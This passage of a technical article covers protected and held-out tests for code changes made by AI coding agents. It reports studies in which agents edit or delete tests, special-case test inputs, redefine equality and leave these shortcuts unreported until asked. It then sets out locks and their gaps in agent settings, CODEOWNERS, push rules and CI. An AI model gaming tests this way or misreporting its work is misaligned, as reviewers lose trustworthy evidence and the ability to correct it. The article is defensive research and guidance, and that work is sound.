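# Protected and held-out tests for code changes made by AI agents

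## What a passing test run shows when an agent wrote the change

Programmers check software mainly by running tests, small programs that call part of the software with chosen inputs and compare the result with the expected one. For decades people wrote both the software and the tests. AI coding agents, which edit files and run commands in a code repository to carry out a task, now write much of both. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found traces of agent use in 22% to 29% of about 128,000 active repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub by February 2026.

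When an agent submits a change, passing tests are often the main evidence that the change is right. That evidence is weaker if the agent could edit the tests, or could read them and shape its code to fit. One of the two main remedies is to protect existing tests, so that edits to them take effect only if the test's owner approves. The other is to hold out acceptance tests, which check required behaviour and decide whether the work is accepted. The agent can't read or edit these tests, and the team runs them on its finished work.

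### Tests, pull requests and green runs

Take a shop whose software has a function for refunds. One of its tests might look like this:

```python
def test_partial_refund():
    order = paid_order(total=80)
    refund(order, amount=30)
    assert order.balance == 50
```

The first line of the body builds a sample order. Programmers call prepared data and set-up like this a fixture, and many tests often share one. The last line is the assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. Some tests use a snapshot instead of a hand-written expected value. The test tool stores a copy of earlier output, such as a whole printed receipt, and the test fails if later output differs. One command replaces the stored copy with whatever the code now produces, even if that result is wrong.

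A change to a shared project normally arrives as a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the base branch, the accepted version of the code. Reviewers read the change as a diff, a list of the lines it removes and adds, and merge it if they accept it. A continuous integration (CI) service automatically runs the project's tests on each pull request and shows the result next to the diff, in green if every test passed. CI usually takes the test files from the pull request itself, so if the pull request edits a test, CI runs the edited version.

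*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) defines a test suite as a finite set of pairs (x, o), where x is an input or a sequence of actions and o is an oracle, the means of judging whether the result is correct. A program passes if it satisfies every pair. Because the suite samples a small part of the possible inputs, far more programs pass it than meet the specification. For example, the refund test above passes both for a function that subtracts the refund from the balance and for one that sets every balance to 50.

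A passing run shows only that the code met the tests' assertions on the inputs they used. Concluding that the change is correct also requires believing that the tests sample the right behaviour and that whoever wrote the code was trying to make a correct change, not just to pass the tests.

### Four ways a green run can mislead

**An existing test was edited or removed.** *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes two cases from a system of agents that repaired failing tests. In one, an agent replaced an assertion that a value equals 5 with an assertion that the value is "truthy", which in JavaScript holds for nearly anything except zero, an empty string or a missing value. In the other, an agent failed several times to fix a navigation test, removed it from the suite, and then reported a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

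A legitimate edit to a test can look much like tampering in a diff, since a new requirement often makes an old expected value wrong and somebody then has to change the test. Agents also don't seem to change existing tests more often than people do. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests with agent involvement against 95,759 with no detectable agent involvement, within 391 Java repositories and adjusting for size. The odds of modifying an existing test were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high for pull requests with agent involvement, and the odds of deleting one were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high. The comparison excludes pull requests that reviewers rejected, and it doesn't show whether each edit was justified.

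**The code special-cases the visible tests.** The agent leaves the tests unchanged but writes code that detects particular test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. For example, a refund function might return 50 whenever the order total is 80. Sion and April cite SpecBench, a benchmark on which frontier agents pass the tests they can see but still fail held-out ones. The difference in pass rates is called the held-out gap, and the failures range from unfinished features to programs that memorise test inputs. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a less obvious form. Agents were asked to build a library and had access to the tests while they worked. They put the state that the tests checked for directly into a throwaway demo, and the library itself was unused or missing.

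**Tests can miss the behaviour that matters even when nobody cheats.** In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues ran the existing tests of 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests that agents had written and maintainers had merged. The tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they executed none. For those pull requests, a passing run is some evidence that the old behaviour still works but no evidence about the changed lines.

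A test can also run a line of code and check almost nothing about it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for its own simulation of a vibrating solid. The test allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a solver that always returned zero would have passed. The agent's tests passed, but the solver failed all six of the benchmark's checks. Old tests can become weak in a similar way when requirements change. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark on which Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour, because only a failure prompts these agents to look at a test.

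**The agent wrote the tests, and they share its misunderstanding.** If an agent misreads the task, its code and tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, give an example from a Java method that compares two pieces of text by content. The buggy version reports a difference when the same text is stored in two different types of object. A model that saw this code while writing tests treated the bug as intended behavior and asserted that the two objects are unequal.

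One study measured the effect on 318 methods with known bugs, using 11 models of the 2025 generation. When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests asserted the bug, compared with 0.46% when they saw the corrected code. Over 90% of the tests that passed on buggy code were valid. The larger effect was on tests that would have caught the bug, which fell from 8.51% with the corrected code to 2.98% with the buggy code. Replacing the code in the prompt with the model's own description of its purpose raised that share to 4.50%, so part of the drop comes from having the code in view.

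All four produce false acceptances, meaning that a suite passes work that does not meet the requirement. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, distinguishes between passes that arise passively because tests are incomplete or misaligned and passes that an agent obtains by actively exploiting the check. An automated review of one of the team's own models found both test tampering and overfitting to visible tests. Under the paper's division, an unwarranted edit to a test or deletion of one is tampering in the strict sense, while special-casing exploits the tests without changing them. Missing behaviour and shared misunderstanding come from tests that are too narrow, which human programmers have always written too. A reviewer cannot tell from the test result which of the four occurred, because the suite passes in every case.

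### What studies of agent-written tests found

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, examined about 33,500 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found that the share touching at least one test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. They note that including a test file does not mean the tests are good.

The evidence that these tests help the agent get the change right is weak. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The projects' own tests determine whether the agent solved each issue. How often a model wrote tests had little relation to how often it succeeded. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved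 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions, asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write new test files and asking Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues, the same number as before, with 27 gained and 27 lost. Gemini solved 5 fewer than before, Kimi 13 fewer and DeepSeek 9 fewer. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals don't rule out a real loss. Kimi's runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 better. The agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment shows little about testing in general.

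The contents of the files may explain some of this. For every model with enough files to analyse, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions on the solved issues where it wrote tests. A print shows the agent a value but, unlike an assertion, does not fail when the value is wrong.

Reviewers need to know how often the code is wrong after the agent's own checks have passed. In *EGSS* (2026), the agent tested its own patch in 440 of 500 runs, and in 157 of those (35.7%) the final patch was still incorrect. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, at the point where the agent first saw a test pass. When the agent had run the module containing the benchmark's hidden tests, 28% of the patches were still wrong. When it had run only its own script, which was rare, 40% were wrong.

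A failing self-test is better evidence than a passing one. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents almost always checked their work, and that when a check reported an error, the error was real about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions also passed the agents' checks.

Stronger models still have this problem. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build 73 software features in successive stages, 263 stages in all, without showing them the results of the hidden tests run after each stage. In 94.9% of the stages that came after a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents' own tests rarely checked previous stages.

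Dipongkor and colleagues took the 64 Java and 605 Python pull requests in which the agent had changed tests, and ran the test suites with and without those changes. With them, average coverage of the changed lines rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. All of the gain came from 23 of the Java pull requests and 136 of the Python ones. In the other Java pull requests, existing tests had often covered all the changed lines already. About three quarters of the other Python pull requests did add new tests, but those tests ran code other than the lines the agent had just written. Error handling had the worst coverage. Tests missed 81% of the new lines in Python's error-catching blocks and 86% in Java's, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines.

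Human contributors may do no better. Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in coverage of production changes between agent-supported and human pull requests in the 95 repositories they could build. In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) also call the coverage gains comparable, but they could measure them in only three projects, with 59 agent commits in total. The agent-written tests in their study had a median of two assertions, compared with one in the human-written tests.

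Milanese and colleagues found that tests added by agents contain some oracle more often than tests people wrote in the same repositories. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2% of agent-authored test patches, but it wasn't comparing them with people's tests. Both findings can be true, because agents' tests can do better than a modest human standard and still check little.

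An obvious response is to have a model write tests from the specification alone, without seeing the code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tried this with four models and ran the suites against a correct human implementation and against wrong ones. The correct implementation passed in only 30% to 56% of cases, so tests written independently of the code often rejected work that met the requirement. The rate at which the suites caught wrong code ranged from 13% to 84%, with wide error margins because few repositories had wrong versions to test. Sion and April got a more encouraging result on a smaller scale. In three services with 46 planted faults, a verifier that started in a fresh context caught more faults than the builder's own tests, and its tests rarely expected the wrong result. A verifier from a different AI company than the builder caught no more faults than one from the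 same company.

### What a reviewer can control

In the shop example, the refund function has 40 existing tests. The task is to add a rule that refunds over 500 need a manager's approval. The agent's pull request changes the function and edits 3 of the existing tests, and all 40 pass.

The reviewer of this pull request has little influence over how the agent reasoned, but can settle three things about the tests.

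- **Who may write them.** If the agent can edit a test that judges its work, a pass may reflect the edit. If the agent is the sole author, the test can repeat its misreading of the task.
- **Who may read them.** Special-casing a test requires knowing, or guessing, what it checks.
- **When they run.** Tests that the agent can run as often as it likes tell it when to stop, so any program that passes them ends the work. Tests that run once, on the finished change, give it nothing to adjust to.

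## Deciding whether the agent may edit, only read, or never see the tests

For each test, a team can let the agent edit it, protect it so that the agent can only read and run it, or hold it out so that the agent never sees it.

Making tests read-only or hiding them hinders an agent even when it isn't trying to exploit them. An agent that renames a function has to update the tests that call it, and it can learn from reading tests what the team expects the code to do. Whether a restriction is worth these drawbacks depends on how often agents exploit the tests they can reach. Measuring this on ordinary tasks is slow, because someone has to read each passing change and judge whether the agent really solved the problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this review by using tasks whose tests no correct change can pass.

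### How an impossible task exposes shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which contains real Python issues, and LiveCodeBench, which contains small algorithm problems that a single function can solve. For each task, they made two altered versions of the tests and left the written specification unchanged.

The one-off version changes a single expected value. In the shop's refund test, for example, it might require a refund of 30 on an order of 80 to leave a balance of 60 instead of 50. The conflicting version keeps the original check and adds a copy with a different answer, so the balance would have to be both 50 and 60. Code that follows the specification fails both versions, so a pass means that the code breaks the specification or that the agent interfered with the tests. Zhong and colleagues therefore call the pass rate on these tasks the cheating rate.

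The agent was instructed not to change the tests and to stop if it found one that contradicted the specification, so it had an acceptable way to respond to such a conflict.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. The researchers checked the SWE-bench ones by running them on the project's real fix and on the unchanged code, both of which should fail. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off alterations and 3.4% of conflicting ones that either the fix or the unchanged code passed, along with tasks whose real fix failed the original tests in their environment. This left 349 tasks in each version. The LiveCodeBench set has 103 tasks in each version and was not checked this way because that benchmark has no standard solutions to run.

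The agents used four kinds of shortcut:

- They edited the tests.
- They special-cased the tested inputs.
- They redefined what "equal" means for the value their code returned, so that any comparison with it came out true.
- They kept a hidden record of earlier calls, so that the same input gave a different answer the second time.

An agent can pass a one-off task, which requires only one wrong answer, by special-casing that input. This doesn't work on a conflicting task, which requires two different answers to the same input, because an ordinary function can't return both. An agent that passes a conflicting task has usually changed the test file or done something more contrived.

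Zhong and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, letting them edit the tests and submit up to ten times. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the cheating, since within SWE-bench, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. This may be because even cheating requires some understanding of the code.

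Every task in the set contains a faulty test, so these rates show how often agents exploit tests when they can't pass them honestly, not how often they do so in ordinary work. Agents can face the same situation in practice when a new requirement has made an old expected value wrong, or when the task is too hard for the model. Some of the counted cases may be misunderstandings, since an agent could decide that the test is a better guide than the specification to what the user wants. Even then, the user ends up with passing tests and code that contradicts the specification.

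### What each setting prevented

Zhong and colleagues compared all three settings on the SWE-bench tasks, running both the altered tasks and the originals.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, largely because of the design. An agent that can't see an altered value can match it only by luck or by writing code that accepts almost anything. Most of the few remaining passes did seem to come from solutions that the agent had generalised to cope with unexpected tests. Hiding the tests takes away the opportunity to cheat, which is usually enough for a reviewer, but the result is weaker evidence of whether the agent would follow the specification if it could cheat.

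Hiding the tests also lowered the pass rate on the original tasks, likely because the tests contain details the issue leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message, and an agent that can't see them has to guess. But the drop probably overstates the loss of good work, because some of the lost passes may never have been legitimate. When the researchers read some of the suspicious runs on the original tasks with visible tests, most did involve cheating, including edited tests and special-casing.

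In the read-only setting, the researchers restored the original test files before scoring, so any edits the agent had made to them didn't count. The pass rate on the original tasks recovered. Editing the tests no longer worked as a shortcut, but special-casing and redefining comparisons still did.

How much read-only access helps depends on how a model cheats. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs, and read-only access was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four shortcuts in more than 14% of their cheating runs. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tests, which read-only access doesn't prevent.

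Hidden tests don't help if the agent can find a published fix, because a copied fix will pass hidden tests as easily as visible ones. In 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, compared benchmark scores under a standard test harness and a stricter one. The pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting fell from 91.2% under the standard harness to 82.0% under the stricter one. Cursor says the standard score of its own model, Composer 2.5, reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. Such copying matters most for benchmarks built from public projects, since a company's new feature usually has no published solution to copy.

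### Rates on newer models

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench and let them edit the tests. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the cheating occurred on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%.

Every cheat Ghosh found was a special case in the code, and no cheating run finished with an edited test file. Making the tests read-only would not have blocked any of these cheats. In 16 of 55 cheating runs, the agent wrote the special case before it ran any tests, so reading the test file was enough to cheat.

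Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but in Ghosh's results the mid-sized model cheated far more than the largest, Opus. Ghosh tested only one company's models on single-function problems, and didn't measure how often Opus solves the original tasks. A model that often fails for other reasons will also have a low cheating rate.

In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) ran two open-weight models on the same 206 small tasks. Qwen3-235B cheated in 18 of 197 completed runs (9%) and Mistral Large 3 in 31 of 203 (15%). As in Ghosh's runs, the agents cheated far more often on one-off tasks (21%) than on conflicting ones (4%). They had to state a reason for every command, which may have affected how often they cheated.

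The two models also cheated in different ways. Qwen changed the tests in 13 of its 18 cheating runs, while Mistral fitted its code to the tests in 28 of its 31. Only 16 of the 49 cheating runs involved changing the tests, so read-only access would have stopped at most about a third of the cheating, and less if agents that couldn't change the tests fitted their code to them instead.

Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding tasks and has published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, also from 2026, gives 45.0% for that model. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of about 40 tasks. If the set is that size, Mythos Preview cheated on three fewer tasks than the other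 two models, which could easily be chance.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic still publishes this measure, as the tables of contents in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 have no heading for it. The Opus 4.8 card reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, though Anthropic describes the effects on its behaviour as only modest.

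Published rates from 2026 range from under 2% to 45%, depending on the model and the tasks. Even models in the same series can differ by a factor of ten. Ghosh's study and the one by Bobadilla and colleagues both used small problems, so the comparison of access settings on multi-file work still relies on results from 2025 models.

### Instructions, a way to stop and repeated submissions

A team can also reduce cheating by changing the agent's instructions, without changing its access to the tests. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. With the two loosest versions, which said little else, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest version also told the model to look for flawed tests, to stop and explain if it found one, and not to shape its code just to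 pass. Under those instructions, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, but o3's fell only to 33%. The wording made no significant difference to performance on the original tasks.

The models had no file-editing tools in these runs and submitted only code, so most of the cheating behind the 92% rate presumably used shortcuts that leave the tests unchanged. Forbidding edits did little to prevent those shortcuts.

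Instructions made much less difference on the multi-file tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones. For Opus 4.1 the rates were 55% and 50%.

Some newer models respond more strongly. Ghosh added one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions and ran the model on 60 one-off tasks. Without that sentence, the model had cheated on 22 of them.

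| Sentence added to the instructions | Tasks cheated on, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of 30 original tasks under each of these conditions, so the added sentences had no large effect on honest work. The most effective sentence mentions no observer, which suggests that fear of being caught isn't the whole explanation. Ghosh warns that the mechanism is unknown and that the effect may not last if training teaches models to discount such notices.

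Adding an instruction against this kind of cheating can reduce it much more in some models than in others. When Anthropic added one, the cheating rate fell from 45.0% to 37.5% for Opus 4.6, from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7. A team can easily add such an instruction, but it would have to test each new model to know whether the instruction still works. The effect of restricting access is easier to predict, because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

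Letting the agent stop and ask for human review also helps. In ImpossibleBench's main runs, the instructions told the agent to stop at a flawed test, but the harness kept returning failed submissions and asking for another attempt. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent end the run by submitting a set phrase that asked for a person to look at the task. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. The pass rate on the original tasks dropped slightly, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on tasks they could have solved. The option is useful only if someone reads the reports and corrects the tests that are wrong.

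Asking the agent what it did can reveal a shortcut. Ghosh asked for a final report after each run, and the agent named its special case in all 55 cheating runs. Sonnet and Opus hadn't mentioned it in any of their 52 cheating runs before being asked.

Averaged over the models Zhong and colleagues tested, letting an agent submit repeatedly, with feedback about which tests failed, raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. The cheating increase is larger, but it applies only to tasks with a faulty test. If 5% of tasks had one, repeated submissions would add about 11 passes on the other tasks and 1 cheating pass for every 400 tasks. Some of the 11 might also be special-casing, which the pass rate doesn't distinguish from correct fixes.

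Limiting submissions may achieve little for visible tests, because an agent that can run them gets the same feedback without submitting. The limit matters more for held-out tests, because each result the agent receives reveals something about what they check.

### Which setting to use

The table sets the four ways that a green run can mislead against the three settings.

| Problem | Agent may edit the tests | Agent may only read them | Agent never sees them |
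|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edited or removed an existing test | Remains | Goes away, if the deciding run uses the owner's copy | Goes away |
| The code special-cases the tests | Remains | Remains | Mostly goes away, if the held-out tests use different inputs from the visible ones |
| The tests miss behaviour that matters | Remains, though the agent can add tests | Remains, though the agent can add tests | Remains, unless the held-out tests cover that behaviour |
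| The agent wrote the tests, and they share its misunderstanding | Remains | Goes away for existing tests, remains for any the agent adds | Goes away, if someone who understands the task wrote the tests |

No setting fixes a suite that checks too little. Hiding a weak test only makes it harder for the agent to notice the weakness.

A sensible default is to make every existing test read-only and give the agent a way to stop and report a test that looks wrong. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, this kept agents from benefiting by editing tests and preserved the pass rate that visible tests allow. It won't stop agents from special-casing the tests, so the reviewer still has to read the code.

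Held-out tests are worth adding when the change creates or alters behaviour, a mistake would have serious consequences, and someone other than the agent can write the tests from the specification. That person needs to understand the task well, since tests that models wrote from a specification alone often rejected correct code. The existing tests can stay visible. Zhong and colleagues tested each setting separately, so there's no direct measurement of combining visible and held-out tests. The combination should keep most of the information that helps the agent and catch code fitted to the visible tests.

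The agent should edit only the tests that its task requires changing, and a passing run that depends on such an edit shouldn't count until the test's owner approves the edit.

In the shop example, the 40 existing refund tests would be read-only. If 3 of them refund more than 500 without a manager's approval, they will fail under the new rule, and the agent should report those tests so that their owner can update them. The team would also write a few held-out tests for the rule, covering a refund of exactly 500, one of 501 without approval and one of 501 with it. The agent would know the rule from the task description, but not which amounts the tests use.

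## Locking existing tests so that only their owner can change them

A lock on a test must keep edits off the base branch until the test's owner approves them, and ensure that the test run that determines whether the agent's change is accepted includes the owner's version of the test. With locks on the agent's machine, the agent learns early that a file is off limits, but most of these locks have gaps. Locks on the code host apply however the agent produced the change.

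### What to lock

Protecting the test directory alone is not enough, because files outside it decide which tests run, how they run and whether a failure counts. Suppose the shop's refund code is written in Python and uses the test tool pytest. The list would then look like this:

| What to lock | In the refund repository | What an unapproved edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | `tests/test_refunds.py` | Weaken or delete an assertion |
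| Fixtures | `tests/conftest.py` | Build sample orders that avoid the difficult cases |
| Snapshots | `tests/snapshots/` | Store a wrong receipt as the expected one |
| Shared helpers | `tests/helpers.py` | Make a comparison accept any value |
| Test-runner configuration | `pytest.ini`, `pyproject.toml` | Leave out failing tests, or load a plugin that changes results |
| Scripts and CI files that start the tests | `.github/workflows/` | Skip the tests, or report success whatever happens |
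| The ownership file | `.github/CODEOWNERS` | Remove the owner's say over everything above |

If the agent tool's own settings enforce part of the lock, those settings need to be locked too. `pyproject.toml` also lists the libraries the project uses, so once it is locked, the agent has to ask before adding one.

The agent should still be able to add tests. The simplest way to allow this is to put an unlocked folder, here `tests_new/`, next to the locked one.

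### Locks on the agent's machine

The simplest measure is a written instruction in the file that the agent reads at the start of each session, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It might tell the agent not to change anything in `tests/`, and to stop and report any test that looks wrong. This works only if the model complies, and strict instructions reduced cheating only modestly on Zhong and colleagues' multi-file tasks. The instruction still helps, because it explains why edits to the tests are refused and tells the agent what to do instead.

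The agent tool's file permissions are firmer, since the tool checks them and the model can't overrule the check. This is a `.claude/settings.json` for the refund repository:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Edit(/tests/**)",
      "Edit(/pytest.ini)",
      "Edit(/pyproject.toml)",
      "Edit(/.github/**)",
      "Edit(/.claude/**)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
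    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The deny rules cover Claude Code's editing tools and the shell commands it recognises as touching a file, such as `sed`. According to Anthropic, they don't cover a program that opens the file itself. A Python script written by the agent could do that, and so could the test tool's own command for updating snapshots.

The sandbox closes this gap for shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code merges the paths in the deny rules into the sandbox's settings, and the operating system enforces them on every shell command and any program it starts. By default, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. With the last two settings in the example, Claude Code instead refuses to start, and the agent can't retry a blocked command outside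 the sandbox. The sandbox doesn't run on native Windows.

A few easy mistakes leave the tests open:

- `Write(/tests/**)` looks like a sensible deny rule, but Claude Code doesn't match any edits against it. Only the `Edit` form works.
- In a developer's personal settings file, `/tests/**` means a folder inside `~/.claude`, not the project's tests.
- Claude Code reads the project's settings from the folder where the session starts and doesn't look in parent folders, so a session started in `src/` gets none of these rules.

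A company can avoid the last two by putting the rules in managed settings, which administrators control and developers can't override. Anthropic notes that developers can still add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a comparable feature in beta called permission profiles. The equivalent configuration is shorter:

```toml
default_permissions = "refunds"

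[permissions.refunds]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.refunds.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"tests" = "read"
"pytest.ini" = "read"
"pyproject.toml" = "read"
".github" = "read"
```

A profile that extends `:workspace` keeps the rest of the project writable and Codex's own settings folder read-only. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, commands can't create, modify, rename or delete files under a path marked `read`, and Codex won't run a command when the operating system can't enforce the profile. But Codex ignores the profile if any configuration file it loads contains an old `sandbox_mode` line, unless an administrator manages the list of allowed profiles. The profile covers only commands that Codex runs in its local sandbox. Outside tools connected to Codex, its cloud service and commands a person has approved to run outside the sandbox have separate controls.

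Both products also support hooks, which are scripts that run before the agent uses a tool and can block the action. Anthropic publishes an example that compares the path of the file being edited with a list of protected patterns and blocks the edit if the path matches one. Claude receives the script's message, which a team can use to tell the agent to report the test to its owner. To protect the refund tests, the team only has to replace the patterns in the list.

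The same script would allow every edit in Codex, because it reads the edited file's path from a field called `file_path`, whereas Codex passes the whole edit in a field called `command`. Codex also skips a new or changed hook until someone reviews and trusts it, unless an administrator manages the hook. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes these hooks as a guardrail and not a complete enforcement boundary, because Codex can often do the same work through another tool.

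A read-only mount doesn't rely on the agent tool at all. The team runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the file system, and attaches the locked files in a form that nothing inside can write to:

```bash
docker run -it -w /work \
  -v "$PWD":/work \
  -v "$PWD/tests":/work/tests:ro \
  -v "$PWD/pytest.ini":/work/pytest.ini:ro \
  -v "$PWD/.github":/work/.github:ro \
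  agent-image
```

Locking the test files blocks changes by scripts and snapshot commands as well as ordinary edits, and it works with any agent. But it protects only the copy on the agent's machine. An agent that can commit and push could still submit an altered test, because Git, the version-control system that records the project's changes, can store a new version of a file without writing it to the working folder. The agent could also copy the tests, edit the copy and run that instead. A passing run that the agent reports from its own machine is therefore weaker evidence than a CI run.

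### Required approval by code owners

On GitHub, a file called `CODEOWNERS` assigns people or teams to paths in the repository. For the refund repository it could read:

```
# The last matching line decides
*                  @shop/developers
/tests/            @shop/refund-owners
/pytest.ini        @shop/refund-owners
/pyproject.toml    @shop/refund-owners
/.github/          @shop/refund-owners
/.claude/          @shop/refund-owners
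/.codex/           @shop/refund-owners
```

On its own, this file only causes GitHub to ask the owners for a review. To make their approval a condition of merging, an administrator has to create a ruleset for the base branch. The relevant options, from GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, are:

- Require a pull request, with at least one approval and a review from code owners.
- Dismiss existing approvals when someone pushes new commits. Otherwise an agent could get its code approved and then add a test edit.
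- Require approval from someone other than the last person to push.
- Require the CI check that runs the protected tests, and name GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, as its expected source. Without a named source, any account with write access can mark the check as passed.

GitHub reads `CODEOWNERS` from the base branch, so a pull request can't change who has to approve it. Once merged, though, it could change who owns the tests for every later pull request, so the file needs an owner too. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the most secure method is to keep the file in `.github/` and assign an owner to it or to the whole folder. That location matters because GitHub looks in `.github/`, then the root folder, then `docs/`, and uses the first file it finds. If the team kept its file in `docs/`, an agent could add one in the root folder that would replace every rule once somebody merged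 it.

GitLab, another code-hosting service, has the same mechanism. According to GitLab's *Code Owners*, it looks for the CODEOWNERS file first in the root folder, then in `docs/`, then in `.gitlab/`, so the root folder is the safe place for it. An administrator requires owner approval by turning on "Code owner approval" next to the protected branch in the repository settings. GitLab's *Syntax of CODEOWNERS file* shows that a caret before a section's name makes approval for that section optional in merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests), so the tests shouldn't be in such a section. According to an older edition of *Code Owners*, anyone on the branch's "Allowed to push" list is exempt from the restriction, so the agent's account shouldn't be on that list.

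Requiring code-owner approval stops an altered test from reaching the base branch without the owner's review, whichever tool made the edit. A passing test run on the pull request may still come from edited tests. Approval also covers the whole pull request, so an owner who approves the new refund rule also approves any test edits that came with it. The lock therefore depends on owners noticing those edits, which gets harder as locks add to their review load. A list of expected tests (a test manifest) can help them.

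### Rules that refuse a push

GitHub can also reject a change earlier, when someone tries to upload it. A push rule called "Restrict file paths" refuses any commit that touches the listed paths, on every branch. The example by ghsioux (2025), in *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets*, uses one to block changes to CI files. Adapted to the refund repository, it would be:

```json
{
  "name": "locked-refund-tests",
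  "target": "push",
  "enforcement": "active",
  "rules": [{
    "type": "file_path_restriction",
    "parameters": {
      "restricted_file_paths": [
        "tests/**/*", "pytest.ini", "pyproject.toml", ".github/**/*"
      ]
    }
  }],
  "bypass_actors": [{
    "actor_id": 1234567, "actor_type": "Team", "bypass_mode": "always"
  }]
}
```

The team would replace the placeholder number with the ID of the refund owners' team, whose members could then still change the files.

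The push rule is stricter than code-owner approval because an agent can't propose a test edit for the owner to consider and has to describe it in words instead. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, push rules work only in private and internal repositories and their forks and require a paid plan, so open-source projects can't use them.

Push rules are most useful for CI files. A new CI file can run as soon as the agent pushes it to a side branch, before any owner has reviewed it, and could mark the required check on the pull request as passed. Requiring the check to come from GitHub Actions doesn't prevent this, because the false result would also come from GitHub Actions. Projects that can't use push rules can give the agent an access token without permission to change CI files, since GitHub rejects such changes from that token.

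### Restoring the tests in CI

None of these measures guarantees that the deciding run uses the owner's tests. CI can do that by discarding the pull request's version of the locked files and putting back the base branch's version before running anything. In the refund repository, this goes in `.github/workflows/protected-tests.yml`:

```yaml
name: protected-tests
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
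jobs:
  refunds:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v5
        with:
          fetch-depth: 2
      - uses: actions/setup-python@v6
        with:
          python-version: "3.13"
      - run: pip install -e . pytest
      - name: Put back the owner's tests
        run: |
          git restore --source=HEAD^1 --staged --worktree -- tests pytest.ini
          git clean -fdxq -- tests
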